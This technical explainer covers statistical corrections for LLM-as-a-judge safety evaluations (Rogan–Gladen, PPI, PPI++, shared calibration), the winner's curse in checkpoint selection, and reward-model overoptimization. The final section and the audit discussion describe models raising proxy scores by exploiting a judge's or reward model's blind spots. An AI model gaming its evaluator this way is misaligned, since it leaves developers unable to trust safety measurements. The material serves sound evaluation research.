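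For the earlier judge, 10,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels split evenly between safe and unsafe give a margin of ±5.0 points around the estimate of 2%. Judging an unlimited number of responses would only reduce it to ±4.9, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. A better split of the labels helps more. Lee and colleagues recommend

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − sp) / (1 − se)]

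which here means about ten safe responses for each unsafe one. With that split, the same 200 labels give ±3.7 points. A developer can get the rough error rates that the rule requires from a pilot set of about ten responses of each kind.

In Lee and colleagues' example, a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 labels 30% of responses positive. They say that an interval shorter than 0.1 requires about 200 human labels, however many responses the judge scores. This case is favorable because the judge would label 30% of responses positive even if none truly were. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. The figure of 200 is also low, since at 95% confidence the published formula gives a length of about 0.13 for 200 evenly split labels and requires about 360 for a length of 0.1.

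In simulations with this judge, intervals that ignored its errors almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the corrected intervals on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1 mini to estimate six models' win rates. The intervals worked there too, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. With an estimated win rate of 50%, the true rate could therefore have been anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

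### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI):

estimate = judge's average on all responses − average of (judge's label − human label) on the human-labeled responses

If unsafe responses are labeled 1 and safe ones 0, the judge's error (its label minus the human label) is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 for a correct label. Suppose the judge flags 6.7% of 10,000 responses. People label 1,000 other responses chosen at random and find that the judge made 49 false alarms and 2 misses. Its average error is (49 − 2)/1,000 = 4.7%, so the corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is 6.7% − 4.7% = 2.0%.

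The judge's average score equals the human average plus the judge's average error, so subtracting that error gives the human average. This works however inaccurate the judge is, provided the labeled responses are a random sample of the kind being scored. It also works for graded scores, as long as the judge and the humans score the same thing.

A bad judge still adds noise, so a tuned version, PPI++, gives it a weight λ:

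estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all responses − judge's average on the human-labeled responses)

If the labeled sample happens to contain unusually many responses that the judge flags, it probably also contains unusually many unsafe ones, and the second term lowers the estimate to compensate. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

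*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The next table uses those formulas to give 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 10,000 judged responses.

| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
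| Human labels alone | ±1.9 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.6 | ±4.1 |
| PPI | ±3.1 | ±3.6 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.7 | ±3.5 |

When 30% of responses are unsafe, every correction does better than the human labels alone. At 2%, Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than the human labels alone, while PPI++ does slightly better by setting λ to 0.26. The margins for 2% are rough, since 200 random responses would include about four unsafe ones.

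Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples with binary labels, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the best-tuned PPI++ has the lowest variance possible. PPI is also unbiased with any number of labels, whereas Rogan–Gladen divides one estimate by another and can be biased when there are few labels. In the paper's simulations, this bias was considerable with 20 labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

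They then compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison used 414 to 494 pairs of responses, with human votes on 10% of them and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. However, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. J was between 0.14 and 0.46 for these judges, so their verdicts could add little information.

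### Which shift each method survives

PPI's advantage disappears if the labeled responses come from a different source than the responses being scored. Lee and colleagues list what must stay the same between the two sets for each method to work. The table adds two worked cases with the same judge and a true unsafe rate of 2%. In the first, people labeled a set in which 20% of responses were unsafe. In the second, they labeled a set in which 2% were unsafe, but the judge's specificity fell from 95% to 93% after the labeling.

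| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate after a change in prevalence | Estimate after a drop in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Share of unsafe responses | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| PPI | Judge's average error | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Conditional calibration | Shares of flagged and of passed responses that are unsafe | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 2.0% | 4.3% |

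Conditional calibration estimates the share of responses that are unsafe. It multiplies the share the judge flagged by the judge's precision, then adds the share of all responses expected to be unsafe but passed by the judge. It suits human-labeled samples selected according to the judge's label, which do not directly give the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Of the four methods, only Rogan–Gladen remains valid when prevalence changes. Lee and colleagues describe their method as unbiased under distribution shift, but this holds only if the shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. They acknowledge that shifts in length, style or type of prompt could violate this assumption. The assumption is demanding for safety judges, since the HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled when Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories.

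One partial remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correct each group's rate, and combine the corrected rates. Lee and colleagues suggest this for future work, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar extension. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence in each comparison instead of its overall average. If the judge is 80% sure of the longer answer when people choose it only 65% of the time, the method lowers its confidence for that group. It can also find groups nobody has named, but only if the numerical features it receives reflect the judge's errors on them. All these remedies need enough human labels in every group.

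### Comparing two models

To compare two models, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for both, which is called shared calibration, or label responses from each model separately. With shared calibration, the specificity cancels from the numerator and the Rogan–Gladen difference is simply

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

If flag rates fall from 6.7% to 5.85%, for example, the estimated improvement is 0.85 / 0.85 = 1 point. This halves the labeling cost, but it requires the judge to make the same errors on both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, works out what happens when it does not. If a developer corrects model A's rate with error rates measured on model B, the bias is

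bias = [θ_A × (se_A − se_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (sp_A − sp_B)] / J_B

Suppose both models have a true violation rate of 2%, and the judge's specificity is 95% on B but 93% on A. If J_B is 0.85, applying B's calibration to both models makes A's corrected violation rate 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.85 = 2.3 points higher than B's. If J_B were 0.3, the same two-point gap in specificity would produce a false difference of 6.5 points.

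PPI++ normally avoids this problem because it uses labels for each model's own responses. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ is adapted to share one model's labels with other models, λ must equal 1/J, which makes the result the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Choosing a different formula therefore cannot remove the risk of sharing labels.

Fiedler tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them. Mistral Large then read their reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, and the shared version used labels only for Qwen's answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. "Positive" here means correct.

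| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The correction more than doubled the judge's own error. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human-labeled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those.

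Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ. A low J indicates that any corrected estimate is unstable, and a ΔJ clearly different from zero rules out shared calibration. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, giving a ΔJ of −0.29 with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The shared estimate in mathematics was still confidently wrong, so an acceptable ΔJ is not enough to justify shared calibration.

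ΔJ is the sum of the changes in sensitivity and specificity, so if sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by five, ΔJ is zero even though both changes raise the estimated rate. On Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but shared calibration gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Developers should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately. The difference in specificity matters most when violations are rare.

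Fiedler also recommends stating whether calibration was shared and what each interval covers. When the diagnostics look bad, developers should weaken their conclusion rather than pick the method with the most convenient result. Separate calibration was safer in these tests, and checking whether sharing is safe requires human labels for both models, which offsets some of the labeling that sharing saves.

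### Modeling grader bias with regression

The methods so far correct a rate without explaining where the judge's errors come from. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, use regression to separate a grader's habits from the quality of the models. For scores from 1 to 10, each response has a position φ on a continuous scale:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

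The regression also estimates cutpoints c₁ to c₉, which divide the scale into the ten scores:

P(score ≤ j) = σ(cⱼ − φ)

β₁ measures how generous a grader is overall, β₂ how good a model is, and β₃ whether a particular grader treats a particular model differently. If c₅ is 0, a response with φ = 0 has a 50% chance of scoring above 5. A stricter grader with an effect of −1 lowers this to 27%.

This separation shows which biases affect a comparison between two models. A judge that is equally strict with both leaves their order unchanged, so a developer can tolerate a large β₁. A difference in β₃ can reverse the order, as can a difference in error rates when both models share one calibration. To estimate the difference in β₃ against a human standard, people must grade responses from both models. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether the judge favors one model or that model's responses are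 better.

The regression is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. When there are several human graders and several judges, Dubois and colleagues group them into human and automated graders. The estimates for graders with few scores then also draw on scores from the rest of their group, and the regression can estimate the average difference between human and judge scores.

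The method can also explain low agreement. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which normally suggests that graders' scores have nothing in common. Removing each grader's average strictness raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how the graders used the scale. In another example, two judges each seemed to favor the model from their own family, but the ranges overlapped and confirming this would take more data. All the worked examples use simulated scores, so they demonstrate the method but do not measure how biased real judges are.

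### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer with a fixed budget for human labels can use them to estimate the violation rate directly or to calibrate a judge and correct its score with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is the better use of the labels, assuming unlimited judged responses and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected judge is more precise |
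|---|---|
| 80% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

PPI++ can save labels in more cases than PPI because it can give little weight to a weak judge. With unlimited judged responses, the variance of its estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from the human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. This multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − r²), so a judge doubles that number only if r is at least 0.71.

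*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is a serious restriction for frontier models, since a better judge may not exist. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller.

A safety classifier can be useful without being more capable than the model it evaluates, because it only has to label responses correctly. The variance formula gives a similar limit when the violation rate is below 50%. A judge cannot double the value of the human labels if it mislabels more responses than are unsafe. In the running example, the judge mislabels 5.1% of responses and only 2% are unsafe, so each human label is worth about 1.3 labels without the judge. Raising the judge's specificity from 95% to 99% would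 increase this to 2.3, and raising it to 99.8% would increase it to 5.2.

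## Sampling noise and unequal judge error in checkpoint selection

A developer might score several checkpoints with a safety classifier that was not used to train them, then keep the one with the lowest violation rate. This can select the wrong checkpoint if the test prompts happen to favor it by chance, or if the classifier makes different errors on different checkpoints. Adding test prompts reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct bias from the classifier's errors and makes the biased ranking more consistent.

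### The winner's curse

Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 500 prompts. To isolate chance, assume that the judge makes no errors. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.97 percentage points

The lowest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the mean, so the checkpoint with the lowest measured unsafe rate should show a rate of about 5 − 1.42 × 0.97 = 3.6%. Its expected rate on new prompts is still 5%. Choosing it does no harm here, since all eight checkpoints are equally safe, but the reported rate is too low, a bias known as the winner's curse.

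The problem gets worse with more candidates. The best of 32 such checkpoints would show about 3.0%. Using more prompts helps, and with 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, the best of eight would show about 4.3%.

Developers usually test all checkpoints on the same prompts. If one checkpoint fails on a prompt, the others often fail on it too, so they share part of the sampling error, and this shared part cannot affect which checkpoint is selected. If the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, the noise specific to each one falls to 0.97 × √0.5 = 0.69 points, and the best of eight has a measured failure rate of about 4.0% on average. The shared error still affects the reported rate, because an unusually easy set of prompts makes every checkpoint look safer.

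Real checkpoints also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case:

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h = s²/σ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e is the noise specific to each candidate, κ is the expected maximum of the draws (1.42 for eight), and h is the fraction of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate that is real. The next table applies the formula to eight checkpoints, each tested on a separate set of 500 prompts, with an average unsafe rate of about 5%. All figures are in percentage points.

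| Spread of true unsafe rates (s) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Selection is still worthwhile when the checkpoints differ, because the winner is better than average. The winner's own score just exaggerates by how much.

### How large the effect is in practice

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set of questions. They then scored the final version on 600 other questions. When the selection set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the other 600, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

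Much of this excess built up over many rounds because the system reused the same questions each time. The formula assumes fresh questions, so the first round is the fairest test of the model. In that round, with 16 questions, the selection score overstated the gains of adopted versions by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0 points after it was adjusted for the system adopting only apparent improvements. Individual settings differed from their predictions by several points.

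Larger selection sets made the scores more accurate but did not always lead to better choices. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers detected no such increase.

These sizes do not carry over directly to safety checkpoints, because Hu and Tang selected instructions, not checkpoints, and scored answers for correctness with fixed rules instead of a learned judge.

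Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied actual checkpoints, although they too scored answers by exact match. They examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. They split the test questions in half and picked each run's most accurate checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it and by 0.05 points on the other half.

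In a separate analysis of 60 runs, choosing checkpoints by accuracy on about 310 validation examples was 0.32 points better than choosing on 32 examples. It was 0.71 points better than choosing by validation loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts the reference answers. The gain over keeping the final checkpoint was only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35, which rules out a large average benefit for these runs but not for every kind of run. The selected checkpoint was better than the final one in 9 of the 19 training setups and worse in 10.

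The winner's curse can also inflate reported scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models and found that the winning prompt's own score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points too high on average. One model scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the winning prompt, but the study's reference value for the tuned prompts was 19.3%, so tuning had seemed to help when it had not.

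However, that reference value describes a random choice among all the shortlisted prompts, weighted slightly toward the better ones. At the study's settings, a prompt that is five points more accurate gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore there because the winner really is better. The study also chose the winner on some questions and scored it on the rest, which gave estimates 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score. That difference is a better guide to how much luck contributed.

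### Auditing an update after selection

The winner's curse can also make a later improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the developer keeps the checkpoint that showed 3.6%, trains it further, and tests the updated model on the same 500 prompts. If the true rate stays at 5% and the parent's favorable sampling error does not carry over, the updated model will show about 5% and look 1.4 points worse. A real improvement would be understated by the same amount.

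Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, use this effect to halve the number of new evaluations needed. They reuse the parent's stored results and test only the update, whereas the usual advice is to discard the old results and test both on new prompts. With 256 stored results, 256 new evaluations give 256 paired comparisons instead of 128.

Their audit counts repairs, where the parent failed and the update succeeded, and regressions, where the reverse happened. It then calculates the probability of getting at least that many repairs from the same total if repairs and regressions were equally likely, and accepts the update if that probability is at most 5%. The audit would accept an update with 15 repairs and 5 regressions (2.1%) but reject one with 14 and 6 (5.8%).

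Chen and Li prove that if the update is truly no better than its parent, the audit accepts it at most 5% of the time, even though the developer chose the parent on the same prompts. The candidates may tend to fail on the same prompts, but the proof has other conditions:

- The prompts are independent draws from one population, which excludes several prompts written from one scenario.
- The same pass-or-fail scoring applies during selection and the audit.
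- The parent is the highest-scoring candidate, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The developer fixes the update's training data, method and random seed without using the selection results.

The last condition matters most for checkpoint selection. If a developer trains the parent further, saves eight checkpoints and audits the one that did best on the old prompts, the guarantee no longer holds, because those prompts helped choose the update. The guarantee also fails for a comparison between two finalists from the original eight.

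In tests on a banking-query task, Chen and Li trained 24 updates with a beneficial recipe and 24 with recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. With 256 new evaluations per update, their audit accepted 22 of the beneficial updates and none of the others. An audit on fresh prompts with the same number of new evaluations accepted 21 of the beneficial updates and none of the others. The two audits were similarly accurate overall, so the advantage of reuse in this test was mainly that it needed fewer evaluations. Chen and Li's audit can stop once the remaining results cannot change its decision, which saved an average of 96 evaluations, compared with 48 for the fresh audit.

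If a learned judge supplies the scores, the guarantee covers the judge's approval, not true safety, as Chen and Li also point out. An update could pass just by exploiting a blind spot in the judge.

### When the judge makes different errors on each checkpoint

Suppose 4% of checkpoint A's responses and 6% of checkpoint B's are truly unsafe. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 on A, and 0.60 and 0.98 on B. The table shows the judge's expected results for 1,000 responses from each checkpoint.

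| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 40 | 60 |
| Unsafe responses flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Safe responses flagged | 29 | 19 |
| **Reported violation rate** | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Corrected with averaged error rates | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Corrected with each checkpoint's own error rates | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The judge picks B, the worse model. It catches the same number of unsafe responses from both models, although B produces more of them, and it wrongly flags fewer of B's safe responses. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it labels 97% of A's responses and 96% of B's correctly.

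Correcting both rates with the judge's average sensitivity (0.75) and specificity (0.975) leaves the checkpoints in the wrong order and widens the gap from 1.0 to 1.4 points. Any shared correction would keep that order, because it applies the same formula to both rates, and if the judge is better than random guessing, a higher reported rate always gives a higher corrected one. Restoring the true order requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each checkpoint.

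Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a simple way to see when a reversal occurs. For each checkpoint, subtract the share of all responses that the judge misses from the share that it wrongly flags:

signed error = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)

where θ is the true unsafe rate. This is +2.5 points for A and −0.5 for B, so the judge shifts the comparison by 3.0 points in B's favor. A is truly safer by only 2.0 points, so the order reverses and B appears to lead by 1.0.

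More prompts make the wrong choice more likely. The next table gives the chance that the judge picks B when it scores independent samples from both checkpoints. The middle column shows what that chance would be if the judge had the same error rates on B as on A.

| Prompts per checkpoint | Wrong choice, equal judge error | Wrong choice, unequal judge error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 62% |
| 500 | 15% | 75% |
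| 2,000 | 2% | 91% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

Retesting the winner on fresh prompts would not expose the mistake either, because the judge would again report about 5.5% for B. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result about statistical models that recommend treatments. In its example, a model predicts outcomes accurately on ordinary data but gives its highest rating to a treatment that has no benefit. Using separate data for selection and evaluation does not remove this error.

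#### Cases of unequal error

Unequal judge error explains most of the reversal in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the judge Mistral Large ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5 although Gemma was more accurate. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it accepted 61% of Qwen's incorrect answers and 65% of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed nearly the same imbalance and put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, so using it to check the first judge would have made a developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

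A judge's error rate can differ between models even when the judge doesn't know which model it is scoring. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out that a judge's accuracy can depend on features that vary between agents, such as the length of an agent's record of actions. They cite an analysis of three judges of web agents, which they did not rerun. The judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest records but only 18–48% among the longest. Long records may be harder to judge for other reasons, so length itself may not be the cause.

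In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score with one shared pair of error rates. The corrected scores ranked the agents incorrectly in all 250 runs, and the average error for one agent reached 24.5 points. The researchers designed the agents to differ in the records they produced, so the test shows how badly sharing error rates can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

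Unequal errors can also arise within one model. Crayton studied how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21) across six kinds of prompt. These counts are small, and the differences across the six kinds were not statistically significant.

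The stronger evidence is a comparison on 300 matched cases. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels. In two other comparisons, both sets of labels gave differences in the same direction. The reference labels came from another LLM, so the study shows that the two scorers disagreed more under one prompt than the other, but not which scorer was right.

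None of these studies measured a judge's errors on successive checkpoints of one training run. Such checkpoints resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the judge's error rates probably differ less between them. But their true unsafe rates also differ less, so a smaller gap in judge error is enough to reverse their ranking. Rewriting responses as stories produced such a gap, and a change in style during training could do the same.

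### Remedies

#### Fresh prompts for the winner

Testing the chosen checkpoint on prompts that were not used to choose it removes the winner's curse from its reported rate, but the new estimate still has sampling error. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is about as large as many of the gains developers want to measure. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

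The developer can use the fresh prompts only once for this purpose. If the winner's score is disappointing and the developer tries the runner-up on the same prompts, those prompts become part of the selection. Fresh prompts correct the reported score, but they don't improve the choice of checkpoint or remove the judge's errors.

#### Human labels on the finalists

Detecting unequal judge error requires blind human labels for responses from each finalist, ideally to the same prompts. The sample must include responses the judge passed, because B's advantage in the example came mostly from unsafe responses the judge missed.

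This requires many human labels when the finalists are close. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level, people would have to label about 1,900 randomly chosen responses from each checkpoint. About 830 labels per checkpoint would be enough if the judge first scored 10,000 responses from each, and developers then sampled flagged and passed responses separately and weighted the results. That figure assumes the best split of labels between flagged and passed responses, which developers can only approximate in advance.

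The cost of human labels is a reason to use the judge to narrow eight candidates to two or three, and to collect human labels only for those. A biased judge can still eliminate the best checkpoint, so a developer may want to include one or two candidates that the judge ranked lower. Choosing between finalists by human labels also reintroduces a small winner's curse. With two equally safe finalists and 1,900 labels each, the winner's measured rate would be about 0.3 percentage points too low.

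Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's results, drawn with known probabilities, and using the labels to correct the judge. In their four-agent test, this kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. They also measured the judge's error rates separately for 48 types of record, defined by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of the records to be scored belonged to types with enough labels. Even with 4,800, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when a random 12% of the records were labeled.

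Majority voting over repeated runs of the same judge can amplify its systematic errors. Ameur and colleagues show that where the judge is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often, which can widen or narrow the measured gap between two models.

Developers should decide how many labels to collect before they start, or use a method designed for repeated checks. In one simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every new result. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs, so someone who stopped as soon as the result looked decisive would often be wrong. A confidence sequence, a wider interval that stays valid under constant checking, contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs.

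#### A margin before switching

A developer can also choose a default in advance, such as the final checkpoint or the model already in use, and replace it only if another candidate leads by a set margin. Suppose the default and seven challengers all have a true unsafe rate of 5%. A margin of about 3.2 points would keep the chance of a needless switch at 5% if each checkpoint had its own 500 prompts, and about 1.0 point would be enough with 5,000. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint lowers these margins because it removes the error they share.

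A developer who wants the best expected result, and is less concerned about needless switches, needs a different margin. Hu and Tang give the following rule for candidates with independent noise:

margin = −μ × e² / s²

where μ is the average true improvement of the candidates over the default. If the candidates are one point worse on average, and both the noise e and the spread s are one point, the margin is also one point. If the spread is only half a point, the margin rises to four, because an apparent leader is then probably just lucky. If the candidates are on average as good as the default, the margin is zero and any lead justifies switching.

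Margins can also reject real improvements. In Hu and Tang's experiments, requiring a statistically significant improvement reduced the final gain on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. Most first rewrites on that task were real improvements, and the strict test rejected too many of them. Choosing a version on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half did not beat simple acceptance over whole runs either. Calibrated thresholds did improve single decisions on fresh questions, and a single decision is closer to choosing one checkpoint at the end of training.

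When a learned judge supplies the scores, the margin should also allow for the judge's error rates differing between checkpoints. If two checkpoints are both truly unsafe 5% of the time, but the judge's sensitivity differs between them by 10 points and its specificity by 1 point, their measured unsafe rates can differ by up to 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 points. A developer who cannot rule out such differences in sensitivity and specificity should treat a lead smaller than 1.45 points as a tie, however many prompts the judge has scored.

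## Selecting checkpoints with the signal that trained them

A developer who trains a model to score well with a reward model can use the same reward model to choose among the resulting checkpoints. The reward model is already running, so scoring the checkpoints takes little extra computation. But training makes a model write more of whatever the reward model overrates, so a later checkpoint may score higher only because it better exploits the reward model's mistakes. True quality can eventually stall or fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

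### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human labels would require many of them at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model's labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model to score well with a proxy and tracked its gold score.

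To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln [π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)] over the responses y that the optimized model writes

Here π and π_init are the probabilities that the optimized and the initial model assign to response y to prompt x. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models are identical. It is 2 if the optimized model is typically about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the initial one to write the responses it produces. For best-of-n sampling it follows directly from n:

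KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues set the initial model's gold score to 0 and found that the score followed simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and training data, and β determines how quickly the gains erode. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| Method | Gold score | Slope | Peak at | Gold score at the peak |
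|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α − 2βd | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | α − β − β ln d | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) |

The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

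Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but the curves have the same shapes as those in the experiment.

| n (approximate) | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, it would peak at d = e^1.5 = 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20.

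### Why the proxy score cannot show the peak

Calculating either peak requires α and β, which Gao and colleagues estimated from gold scores. The proxy scores kept rising without a peak, eventually in rough proportion to d. A developer who saw only the proxy column in the table would choose n = 22,000, although n = 147 gives equally good responses with far less computation. Scoring the candidates on new prompts would not help, because the proxy has the same weaknesses there.

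This problem is more serious than the winner's curse, which leaves the top-scoring candidate overrated but still the best choice on average. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain why the gold score falls while the proxy score rises.

During training, developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. It had an effect like stopping training early, so the developer still had to find out where to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

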